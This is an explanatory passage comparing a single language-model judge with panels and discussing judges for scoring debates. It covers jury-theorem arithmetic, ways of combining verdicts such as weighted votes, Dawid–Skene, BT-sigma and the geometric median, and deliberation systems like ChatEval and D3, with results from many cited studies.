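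There is some evidence that language-model judges make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, examined the most confident mistakes of Jev, a cheap model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Three language-model judges from different companies scored the same items, and 96% of their verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have matched. Overlap like this would explain why a panel's best member can sometimes match the whole panel.

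A cheaper way to use a second model is to let it decide the easy cases. Li and colleagues accepted Jev's verdict when it was confident and passed the rest to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs, GPT-6 judged only 31%, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets of questions, GPT-6 judged 74% of the pairs, and the combination saved only a quarter of the fee for the same accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch found that such combinations beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when they chose the cut-off using the correct answers, so the main benefit is lower cost.

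Price is also a poor guide to which judge is strongest. GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol in Li and colleagues' tests, but the two were equally accurate on JudgeBench.

### When the judge is replaced

The main objection to relying on one judge is that scores for the same texts may change when the evaluator replaces it. Companies regularly retire old models, so the evaluator will eventually have to switch. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2.

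Upgrading the judge did not reliably improve accuracy. Going from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%, but on PandaLM the largest Qwen3 was no better than the smallest. Moving from one MiniMax release to the next never made a significant difference. The most accurate judge also depended on the task. When the researchers added two more models for comparison, a different judge was the most accurate on each of the three pairwise datasets.

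Across the eight judges, accuracy on LLMBar and reversal rate had a correlation of −0.957, so the more accurate judges were much less affected by order. This supports choosing a strong judge, although the correlation comes from one dataset and two model families. Part of it probably reflects the gap between the families. Even MiniMax-M2.7, the newest release and the most accurate judge on PandaLM, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed, compared with 32% for the smallest Qwen3.

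Other replacements have gone worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a system that used a judge to pick the top 30% of a set of proposals. After an upgrade from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, 59% of the selection changed, and the new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of successive model versions on student essays, which are closer to arguments. Agreement with human scores rose slightly from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6. All the models ran on a hosting service, so changes in the service's software could also have affected the results.

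An evaluator who relies on a single judge can use a model with downloadable weights, which nobody can change or withdraw, and can rescore old debates whenever the judge changes. If a new judge is simply harsher, both debaters lose points and the winner stays the same. If it ranks arguments differently, the winner can change.

If one of a panel's three judges starts giving scores 0.6 points lower, the panel's average falls by only 0.2. But the evaluator has three models to replace, probably at different times, so such shifts happen more often than with a single judge.

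### Arguments without a right answer

Nearly all the evidence for strong judges comes from questions with known answers. Subramanian also compared the judges with people's ratings of how helpful 300 chatbot answers were, and found no advantage for stronger judges. Every set-up, from Haiku 5.5 to Opus 5.5 with reasoning, had a rank correlation of 0.43 or 0.44 with the human ratings, even though Opus had beaten Haiku by almost 25 points on JudgeBench. Noise in the human ratings may hide some of the difference, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because six cheap decision models scored slightly higher.

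Strong judges were also easy to sway with rhetoric. In Subramanian's tests, adding fake citations to the worse answer changed about 30% of verdicts for every language-model judge, including Opus. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed most verdicts, although the content stayed the same. Strong judges were better at catching bad reasoning. When the better answer contained an inserted fallacy, Opus correctly changed its verdict 93% of the time.

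Debaters also make factual claims that a judge may be unable to check. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and two cheaper judges whether 200 chatbot replies contained made-up information, without giving them any sources. All three performed close to chance. GPT-5.4 did best, at 56%, but its average confidence was 96%. When the judges assessed summaries with access to the original documents, GPT-5.4 matched the labels 69% of the time. The two sets of texts differed in other ways, but it would make sense to give a debate judge the debaters' sources along with the transcript.

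## The case for a panel of different models

The main argument for a panel is that if several judges are usually right and make different mistakes, most of them will rarely be wrong about the same debate. In practice, an evaluator also seldom knows in advance which model will judge debates best, and using a panel avoids relying on one guess.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out the arithmetic for human voters in 1785. In his theorem, a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one of the options is correct. Each voter picks the correct one with the same probability p. The voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong tells you nothing about the others. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. For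 an odd number of voters n, that chance is

P = sum of C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right.

Take three judges who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other panels:

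| Number of judges | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 60% | Each right 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 73.3% | 26.7% |

If each judge is right less than half the time, adding independent judges makes the panel less accurate. Judge models can be this inaccurate on texts designed to mislead them. The smallest Qwen3 judge in the previous section was right on only 46% of LLMBar pairs.

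Real judges also differ in accuracy, and as the previous section showed, weak partners can drag down a strong judge. Suppose the strong judge is right with probability a, and its two partners are each right with probability b. The partners change the result only when both of them disagree with the strong judge, so the panel gains if they are more likely to be right in those cases. With independent errors, that happens when

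(b / (1 − b))² > a / (1 − a)

Adding two judges that are each right just over 60% of the time improves on a single judge with 70% accuracy. If the single judge has 93% accuracy, the added judges need to be above 78%. So a panel is easiest to justify where no single judge is very accurate, which may well be true of debates on open questions.

The theorem also requires a correct answer, and nobody can look up who deserved to win a debate about rent control. We could define the correct verdict as the one that a large group of careful people would reach, but then the theorem is only about agreement with those people. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) reviews later theorems with more realistic premises. Independence is the most doubtful premise for language models, and a later section covers measurements of it.

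### How judges can differ in what they know

Chang hoped that his three judges had different knowledge bases, although all came from OpenAI. "Different knowledge bases" can mean several things, some more useful to a panel than others.

Models can learn from different training data. Most developers rely heavily on the public web, so their data overlaps a lot, but they differ in what else they add and when they stop collecting. If a debater cites a law passed last spring, a model whose training data ends earlier can't tell whether the law exists.

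Developers also tune their models to write answers that people, or other models, rate highly. This tuning affects a judge's standards more than its factual knowledge. Two models may have the same information about a study with only 40 participants, but one may treat the small sample as a serious flaw while the other gives the debater credit for citing a study at all.

An evaluator can make judges differ more by letting them look up different information. One judge could receive the debaters' sources, and another could search official statistics. Each would then have evidence that the other lacks, even if both were copies of the same model.

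The simplest option is to give copies of one model different prompts. For example, one copy could look for fallacies while another checks whether each rebuttal addresses the point it responds to. The prompts give the model no new facts, but they may still help because a model doesn't always use all the information it learned in training.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 judges, made by combining ten recent models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge marked 600 answers to very hard exam questions as right or wrong, with the correct answers provided. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average but differed in leniency, the share of a judge's errors that consisted of accepting a wrong answer. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56 percentage points, and a more detailed prompt lowered it by 29 points.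 Reasoning effort made no difference.

This is encouraging for panels, since a strict judge and a lenient one can offset each other. But the accuracy figure is partly circular. For 553 of the 600 answers, the researchers treated a verdict shared by at least 90% of the same judges as the truth, so any mistake that nearly all the judges shared would have counted as correct.

### When a vote discards what one judge knows

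Suppose a debater's whole case depends on a false premise, and three judges each have an independent 60% chance of spotting it. At least one will spot it 93.6% of the time, because all three miss it with probability 0.4³, or 0.064. But a majority will spot it only 64.8% of the time. In 28.8% of debates, exactly one judge spots the false premise and the other two outvote that judge.

One fix is to count an objection from any judge, but this creates more false alarms than requiring a majority. If each judge also has a 10% chance of objecting to a sound premise, at least one will object in 27.1% of debates, while a majority will object in only 2.8%.

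Both effects appear in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), in which 14 models checked feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled part of the feedback as valid or invalid. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When votes from any four of the 14 judges were enough to reject a piece of feedback, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

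One member of the panel, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback on its own but also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so in every 1,000 items Gemini would reject about 40 invalid ones and 150 valid ones. A panel that rejected everything its strictest member rejected would therefore discard mostly valid feedback. The threshold of four came from the human labels, so an evaluator without labels would have had to guess it.

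### The panel of LLM evaluators

The best-known experiment in favour of panels comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), by Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at Cohere, a company that develops language models. At the time, most evaluators used GPT-4 as their only judge. The researchers replaced it with three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They called the group a "panel of LLM evaluators". All of these models are now old.

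In five of the six tests, the judges marked short factual answers, not arguments. A judge saw a question, a chatbot's answer and a reference answer, and decided whether the two answers matched. For example, a long sentence about George Washington leaving office on 4 March 1797 matches the reference "March 4, 1797". Three of the test sets came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The other two, Bamboogle and a second set from HotpotQA, had questions that required several searches. The panel decided by majority vote, and the researchers compared its verdicts with those of professional annotators on about 3,100 answers.

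The sixth test was closer to judging a debate. Judges rated chatbots' replies to 500 difficult prompts against a baseline model's replies on a five-point scale, and the panel's score was the average of its members' scores. The researchers then compared the panel's ranking of nine chatbots with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena.

The first five columns below give each judge's kappa with the annotators, and the last gives the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena (Kendall's tau). Verga and colleagues reported no GPT-4 results for the questions that took several searches.

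| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, several searches | Bamboogle | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | – | – | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | **0.886** | 0.885 | 0.676 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | **0.873** | 0.849 | **0.898** | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.827 | 0.846 | 0.730 |
| Panel | **0.763** | **0.906** | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.896 | **0.778** |

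The panel beat GPT-4 wherever the researchers tested both, and it beat the average of its own members on all six tests. It beat every individual member on only three of them, and on the other three one member did slightly better alone. Averaged over the five question sets, the panel's kappa was 0.861 and Haiku's was 0.853, so Haiku alone would have done almost as well.

The panel's advantage on Chatbot Arena is also smaller than it looks. Nine chatbots make 36 pairs, and the panel's tau of 0.778 means it put 32 of them in the same order as the human voters. Haiku matched the voters on 31 pairs and GPT-4 on 30.

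The better argument for the panel is that nobody could have known beforehand to choose Haiku. Command R was the best member on two of the tests and GPT-3.5 on one. The panel always ranked first or second and never did much worse than the best member.

The panel was also seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo because it used small models. It cost $1.25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $4.25 per million of output, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo.

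The researchers also found that the panel treated chatbots more evenly. On the HotpotQA questions that took several searches, they measured how far each judge overrated or underrated each chatbot relative to the annotators. The spread of these errors was 2.2 percentage points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. The spread matters for rankings because a judge's errors can change the order only if they differ between chatbots.

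#### GPT-4's odd weakness

GPT-4 was the most capable model in the experiment, but it was the worst judge on Natural Questions. A simple program that checked whether the reference answer appeared word for word in the chatbot's answer had a kappa of 0.651, and GPT-4 scored lower. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using its own knowledge to decide whether answers were true, when its task was only to compare them with the reference answers.

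Much of GPT-4's weakness came from the prompt. Its kappa was 0.518 with no worked examples and 0.627 with the standard examples. An instruction not to overthink the task or worry about real-world facts raised it to 0.725, about the same as GPT-3.5's.

The new prompt had the opposite effect on GPT-3.5, whose kappa fell to 0.509. The panel's kappa also fell, from 0.763 to 0.699, which was lower than that of either GPT-4 or Haiku. So how the panel compared with GPT-4 on this dataset depended on the prompt, and one model's poor performance was enough to lower the kappa of a panel of three.

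Current panels often use much stronger models. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 decide by majority vote whether an answer about office documents meets each requirement. Gemini was the strictest. The researchers removed one judge at a time and found that the remaining two often disagreed, which they took as a reason to keep all three. These disagreements mean that the third judge often decides the result, but they don't show that its decisions are usually correct.

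### Simple ways to combine verdicts

The rule for combining verdicts can matter as much as the choice of judges. Suppose three judges give these scores out of 10 to the two debaters:

| | Debater A | Debater B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 7 | 6 | A |
| Judge 2 | 8 | 7 | A |
| Judge 3 | 3 | 9 | B |
| **Mean** | 6.0 | 7.3 | B |
| **Median** | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| **Majority** | 2 votes | 1 vote | A |

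Three standard rules give three different results. The mean reflects how strongly each judge prefers one debater, so Judge 3's six-point gap outweighs the one-point gaps of the other two. This is useful if Judge 3 has found a serious flaw in A's case, but it gives more influence to any judge that usually uses the whole scale. The majority rule ignores the size of the gaps and counts every judge equally.

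The median takes the middle score for each debater, so a single extreme score has little effect. But taking each debater's median separately can produce a result that no judge gave. Here the middle score for A comes from Judge 1 and the middle score for B from Judge 2, and the result is a tie, though no judge scored the debate as one. Taking the median of the three margins (+1, +1 and −6) would make A the winner by a point.

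If judges report probabilities, averaging them keeps information about each judge's confidence that a vote loses. Suppose two judges give A a 45% chance of being the better debater and the third gives A 95%. B wins the vote by two to one, but A's average is about 62%. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) tested this with models that answered questions. Majority voting was right 63.0% of the time, and an equal-weight average of the models' probabilities was right 71.4%.

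### Weights learned from data

More accurate judges should have more influence. If a judge is right with probability p and its errors are independent of the others', the best weight for its vote is

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose Judges 1 and 2 prefer A and are right 60% of the time, while Judge 3 prefers B and is right 75% of the time. Judges 1 and 2 get weights of 0.41 each, or 0.81 together, and Judge 3 gets 1.10, so B wins despite the majority for A. A judge that is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

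The evaluator can estimate these accuracies from debates that people have already judged. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a judge's weight is the logarithm of (correct verdicts + 1) / (wrong verdicts + 1). A judge with 15 correct verdicts out of 20 gets 0.98. A judge with 3 out of 4 has the same accuracy but gets only 0.69, because four debates are weak evidence that it is right 75% of the time.

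The Dawid–Skene method needs no human verdicts. Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979, long before language models. For a panel of debate judges, it works roughly like this:

1. Treat the majority's choice as the provisional winner of each debate.
2. Estimate how often each judge picks the first speaker when the first speaker is the provisional winner, and how often it picks the second speaker when the second is.
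3. Use these rates to weight the votes and work out how likely each speaker is to be the true winner.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The method can correct for some position bias because it estimates two rates for each judge. Suppose a judge picks the first speaker in 90% of the debates that the first speaker deserves to win, but also in 60% of those that the second speaker deserves to win. Its vote for the first speaker then has a weight of ln(0.9/0.6), or 0.41, while its vote for the second has a weight of ln(0.4/0.1), or 1.39, because it votes that way less often.

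*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found that, in simulations with independent judges, learned weights beat equal votes whenever the judges differed in quality. Weights can also help a panel reach the right answer when only a minority of judges choose it. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, on questions where the right answer was not the clear favourite, majority voting was right 6.2% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a panel with weights learned without labels.

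Results with real judges can be much less impressive. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used nine leading models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been with independent errors, and the best single judge did at least as well as the panel in every condition. Established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap, even when given the correct answers, since changing the judges' weights can't do much if they make the same mistakes.

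The amount of data matters too. *AGORA* (2026) learns weights for graded scores and uses a text's scores on each criterion to help estimate its quality on the others. It needed several times fewer items than Dawid–Skene to reach the same accuracy. On 100 randomly chosen panels, its scores also correlated better with human ratings than those of other standard methods. But the researchers warn that weights learned only from the judges inherit any bias that all the judges share. If every judge gives confident prose higher scores, a method without human labels will treat that shared bias as a sign of reliability.

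### BT-sigma

Dawid–Skene works with votes on separate items. For pairwise comparisons, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, developed BT-sigma, which ranks texts and estimates the judges' reliability at the same time. It extends the Bradley–Terry model from the first section by giving each judge k its own number σ_k. With s for the logarithm of an argument's strength, the formula becomes:

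P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j) / σ_k))

A small σ means a judge's preferences closely follow the differences in strength. If two arguments differ by 1, a judge with σ = 0.5 should prefer the stronger one with probability 0.88, and a judge with σ = 2 with probability 0.62. A computer then searches for the strengths and σ values that best fit all the judges' stated probabilities. During the search, each judge's disagreement with the current ranking counts in proportion to 1/σ, so disagreement from the judge with σ = 0.5 counts four times as much as the same disagreement from the judge with σ = 2.

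BT-sigma uses no human ratings, so it estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of its choices. No ranking can fit circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so a judge that often makes them gets a large σ. Qian and colleagues also average each judge's probabilities over both orders of presentation before fitting the model, to reduce position bias.

BT-sigma was tested with eight small open models on summaries of news articles (SummEval) and replies in conversations (Topical-Chat). The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. For the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, it shows the better of two ordinary Bradley–Terry fits.

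| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight judges' probabilities | 45.15 | 54.64 |
| Bradley–Terry, equal weights | 49.40 | 58.50 |
| BT-sigma | 50.50 | 59.92 |
| Gemma-2-9B alone | 50.40 | 63.66 |

BT-sigma beat simple averaging by more than five points on both SummEval and Topical-Chat. Most of that gain came from fitting a ranking, while the reliability estimates added 1.1 points on SummEval and 1.4 on Topical-Chat. The full panel did about as well as Gemma alone on SummEval and clearly worse on Topical-Chat.

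On a third dataset, of search results, BT-sigma scored 46.92, higher than any individual judge. However, Qian and colleagues kept only 7 of the 21 queries, because the judges' choices on the other 14 were close to random.

The σ values measured consistency better than accuracy. On SummEval, 1/σ correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a judge made circular choices, and at 0.72 with how well it agreed with people. A judge that always picks the longer argument never makes circular choices, so BT-sigma could give it too much weight. The method also needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible replies. Many commercial models don't provide them, so Qian and colleagues used only open models.

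### Limiting the harm one broken judge can do

Sometimes a judge fails completely. It may refuse to answer, or return a reply that the scoring program can't read and records as zero. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) counted such failures in 13 open models. The average failure rate was 0.6% on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, but the smallest model failed on 33% of the second benchmark's items. A mean is vulnerable to such failures because a single wild score can move it as far as the scoring scale allows.

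RoPoLL replaces the mean with the geometric median. It treats each judge's scores as a point and finds the position with the smallest total distance to all the points. The calculation starts at the mean, weights each judge by one divided by its distance from the current position, moves to the weighted average, and repeats. Judges far from the others lose influence at each step.

In the example above, the points are (7, 6), (8, 7) and (3, 9), with A's score first. The mean is (6.0, 7.3), and the first step moves it to (6.5, 7.0). Further steps converge on about (7.0, 6.5), so A wins by half a point. The ordinary median gave a tie because it is calculated separately for each debater. The geometric median uses each judge's two scores together, so it accounts for Judge 3 being far from the other two.

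Acharya and colleagues tested this on chatbot answers that people had rated from 0 to 4 on five qualities. They replaced 30% of the judges' ratings with corrupted ones, in which every quality randomly got the lowest or highest possible score. With three small judges, the typical error was about 1.45 for the mean and 1.18 for RoPoLL. A single judge with 18 times as many parameters as the three together had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption.

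Without any corruption, RoPoLL's error was up to 6.4% higher than the mean's, with a median increase of 0.9%. The mean was also slightly better when the researchers added unbiased random noise. RoPoLL offers no protection when at least two of the three judges fail on the same item, which would happen on 21.6% of items if each judge failed independently on 30% of them.

The researchers also report that RoPoLL can cut the error by a factor of several hundred. Those results come from tests with corrupted scores far outside the scale, which a simple range check would catch. All the corruption in the main tests was artificial, so it is unclear how much RoPoLL would help with errors that judges make on their own.

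Repairing bad outputs may help more than a better rule for combining the judges' votes. In the programming experiment by Jain and colleagues, 9.7% of verdicts were missing at first. When the researchers used the panel's majority vote to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, the largest error was 14.8 percentage points. It fell to 4.8 points after they recovered most of the missing verdicts, and to 2.8 after they also switched from a majority vote to the four-judge veto.

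None of these formulas shows why Judge 3 gave A only 3 points. RoPoLL discounts that score, which is right if the judge's output was garbled, but if Judge 3 was the only judge to notice that A's main statistic was false, then RoPoLL has discounted the most useful verdict on the panel. The scores are the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to read the judge's reasons to know which one occurred.

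## The case for judges that discuss before they decide

A judge that detects a false statistic, as Judge 3 may have done, could report it to the others before the panel decides. Some evaluators have their judges exchange reasons for this purpose. Critics object that discussion can spread one judge's mistake or bias as easily as a fact.

### What a vote leaves out

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors a panel of models misses when it decides by majority vote. The panels looked for faulty steps in 200 solutions to advanced maths problems, in which people had marked about 780 errors. Each model first listed the errors it found on its own. When a majority had to flag a step for it to count as faulty, the panels caught only 38% to 63% of the errors, though 86% to 93% of the steps they flagged were faulty.

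The researchers then let the models discuss their lists. A moderator model, which could see neither the problem nor the solution, chose who spoke next and prompted judges to defend or drop disputed points. The discussion ended when all the judges agreed or none produced new points. After discussion, a panel of five small and medium-sized open models caught 77% of the errors. The panel scored 80.8 on a measure that combines the share of faulty steps caught with the share of sound steps passed, while its best member scored 65.4 alone.

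Most of that gain, though, came from keeping errors that only one judge had listed. Accepting every error on any judge's list, with no discussion, did nearly as well, and discussion beat this method in only four of six panels.

### ChatEval

An early system for discussion between judges came from Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ChatEval*. It compares two answers to a question in four steps:

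1. Each judge receives the question, both answers and a persona, such as a member of the general public, a news author or a critic.
2. The first judge gives its assessment.
3. The next judge reads that assessment and responds, and the system adds each contribution to a shared history.
4. After a set number of turns, usually two, the judges give their final verdicts.

Chan and colleagues also had the judges speak simultaneously, with or without another model summarising each round. All three formats reached similar accuracy at their best.

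The main test used 80 open-ended questions. For each question, three people had chosen the better answer by majority vote. The judges in each run were copies of one model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The table shows how often the judges matched the human majority.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 53.7% | 60.8% |
| Several personas, no discussion | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Several personas with discussion | 60.0% | 63.8% |

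With only 80 questions, the gain over one judge amounts to about five questions for GPT-3.5 and two or three for GPT-4.

Discussion helped only when the judges had different personas. When the researchers told every GPT-3.5 judge that it was "an Annotator", the discussion matched the human majority 53.8% of the time, no better than one judge. Copies of a model with identical instructions probably make similar points, so discussion adds little. Personas without discussion added less than two points. Adding personas also helped, but adding turns did not.

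### D3

Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, split evaluation among three courtroom roles. Each advocate argues for one answer. A judge scores their arguments on criteria such as accuracy and relevance. A jury of models with personas, such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur, then reads the whole transcript.

The jurors score both answers without talking to each other, and each writes down its reasons. The majority decides, and the judge's scores break ties. The jurors can therefore learn from the advocates without pressuring one another, although they see the judge's scores, which could influence them.

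D3 has two protocols for the arguments:

- **MORE** (Multi-Advocate One-Round Evaluation) gives each answer three advocates. They write their arguments at the same time, and the system merges them into one case per answer. The judge scores the two cases once, and the jury votes.
- **SAMRE** (Single-Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation) gives each answer one advocate. In every round, the advocates respond to their opponent's last argument and to the judge's feedback. The rounds stop when the gap between the judge's scores settles down or the debate reaches its spending limit. In 58% of cases they stopped by the second round.

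GPT-4 Turbo played every role in the main tests. On MT-Bench, the results were:

| Method | Agreement with people | Tokens per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 2,800 |
| D3, MORE | 85.1% | 3,050 |
| D3, SAMRE | 86.3% | 4,650 |

The gains on two other benchmarks were similar, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the advocates. Five jurors without personas reached 81.3%, and adding personas raised this to 85.1%. One juror without a persona got 72.5%, with a kappa of 0.45, exactly the same as the ordinary single judge. Either these are the same test, or hearing the advocates made no difference to a lone juror. Either way, most of the gain in the published figures came from using more jurors.

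The personas helped by 5.7 points on subjective tasks, such as writing and ethics, and by 0.5 points on tasks with a right answer. That is encouraging for judging debates, where the advocates would argue about which debater did better.

D3 also hides the source of each argument from the judge and jurors. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) gives a reason to do this. In discussions between five models on four sets of questions, knowing who had given an answer had a larger effect in the second round than in the first.

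Newer models can gain even more from a structured exchange. *VeRA* (2026) compared a debate system with a single GPT-5.2 judge on 195 candidate answers to 58 problems. The single judge accepted an average of 24.7 wrong answers per run, and the debate system accepted 3.0. The debate system also rejected fewer correct answers, 21.0 compared with 27.7. But it made up to 25 model calls per answer, while the single judge made one, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

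### How a discussion can spread a bias

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion makes judges more biased. One model scored two answers. A second model read the verdict, criticised it and gave its own. The first model could then keep or change its scores, and the exchange ran for three rounds.

To measure bias, the researchers changed one detail of the prompt and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. They tested four changes: reversing the order of the answers, padding one answer with extra text, claiming that most people preferred one answer, and asking the judge to reason through the question for itself first. These are the averages over nine pairings of judge and critic and two sets of questions:

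| Change to the prompt | Before discussion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order reversed | 78.1% | 68.7% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
| One answer padded | 74.1% | 65.7% | 65.3% | 65.9% |
| "Most people prefer" one answer | 73.2% | 68.8% | 68.6% | 69.1% |
| Reasoning first | 83.1% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 72.7% |

The first round made verdicts about eight points less consistent on average, and later rounds barely changed that. This was true of every pairing, including those with the strongest model, DeepSeek-V3.

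The figures probably exaggerate the problem. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, which put pressure on the judge to change its verdict even when it was right. The measure also counts every change as bias, including random ones. A judge that changes its verdict after reasoning through the question may have improved it.

A second experiment shows more directly that the critic's own bias matters. The researchers used a critic with PINE, a modification to how a model processes text that stops the order of the answers from affecting its verdict. After three rounds with this critic, 83% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on MT-Bench stayed the same when the order of the answers changed, compared with 65% when the critic was a copy of GPT-4o-mini and 79% with no discussion. Llama 3.3-70B reached 82% with the PINE critic, 73% with a copy of itself and 81% alone. PINE ran on a different model, Qwen1.5,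 which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result supports both sides of the debate about discussion, because a critic can make a judge's verdicts more consistent or less.

Ma and colleagues also tried a design without discussion, in which a "meta-judge" read the verdicts of two to four models and either picked the best one or wrote its own. This avoided most of the harm that discussion caused. The meta-judge was only 1.4 points less consistent than a single judge on average, and no more sensitive to order. But adding PINE, the least biased model, made little difference, because the meta-judge picked PINE's verdict less often than it would have by chance.

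Giving judges personas can also bias their scores. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus: Downward Bias and Role Asymmetry*, had a strict judge and a lenient one discuss 600 Korean essays, then averaged their scores. Human raters gave the essays 3.49 out of 5 on average, and a single neutral judge gave 3.35. The strict and lenient pair gave 2.90, well below the midpoint of the scores they gave separately, because the lenient judge lowered its scores during discussion much more than the strict judge changed its own.

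The rank correlation with human scores also fell, from 0.50 for one judge to 0.42 for the pair, so the pair did not lower every essay's score by the same amount. Two neutral judges reached 0.45 after discussion, which is still worse than one judge. Whether ChatEval's advice to use different personas helps therefore depends on which personas the evaluator chooses.

### Counting corrections and new errors

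Supporters and critics make different predictions about which verdicts will change. An evaluator can check by recording every judge's verdict before and after the discussion, then comparing both with the right answer or a human reference. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, kept this kind of record for groups of three copies of one model. The models were answering multiple-choice questions, not judging arguments. One group's results on 200 questions were:

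| | Majority right after discussion | Majority wrong after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority right before** | 146 | 6 |
| **Majority wrong before** | 5 | 43 |

Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%, which makes the discussion look almost irrelevant. In fact it fixed five answers and spoiled six.

A much larger set of 6,525 discussions corrected 804 errors and introduced 251 new ones. Counting only the new errors would have made discussion look harmful overall.

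Some corrections might also happen without discussion, if each model reconsidered its answer alone. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared the two. Discussion improved little on a vote taken at the start, and it led all three models to agree on a wrong answer for more questions. After 12 rounds of discussion, the three models were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each reconsidered alone. A unanimous verdict after a long discussion is therefore weak evidence, and the evaluator should keep the original verdicts.

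*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a debate panel. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated factual claims about science and technology, one defending the truth and the other a falsehood. The judges were panels of three or seven models. The researchers first used prompts to give some judges a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. The judges recorded their verdicts before the debate, after it, and after discussing it with each other.

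The discussion raised members' average accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models from different companies. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, average accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus significantly lowered their accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Judges in the minority were much more likely to switch than judges in the majority, but whether they switched in the right direction depended on the panel:

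| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three from different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven from different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels made up of copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer was more likely to give it up than a lone judge with the wrong answer was to correct it. Discussion is supposed to have the opposite effect, and in the mixed panels it did, although the difference was statistically clear only with seven judges.

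This result may not be due entirely to mixing models and letting them talk. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, which may have contributed. Carro and colleagues also did not test voting in mixed panels. The 64.3% is the average accuracy of individual judges, and a simple vote before the discussion might have done as well.

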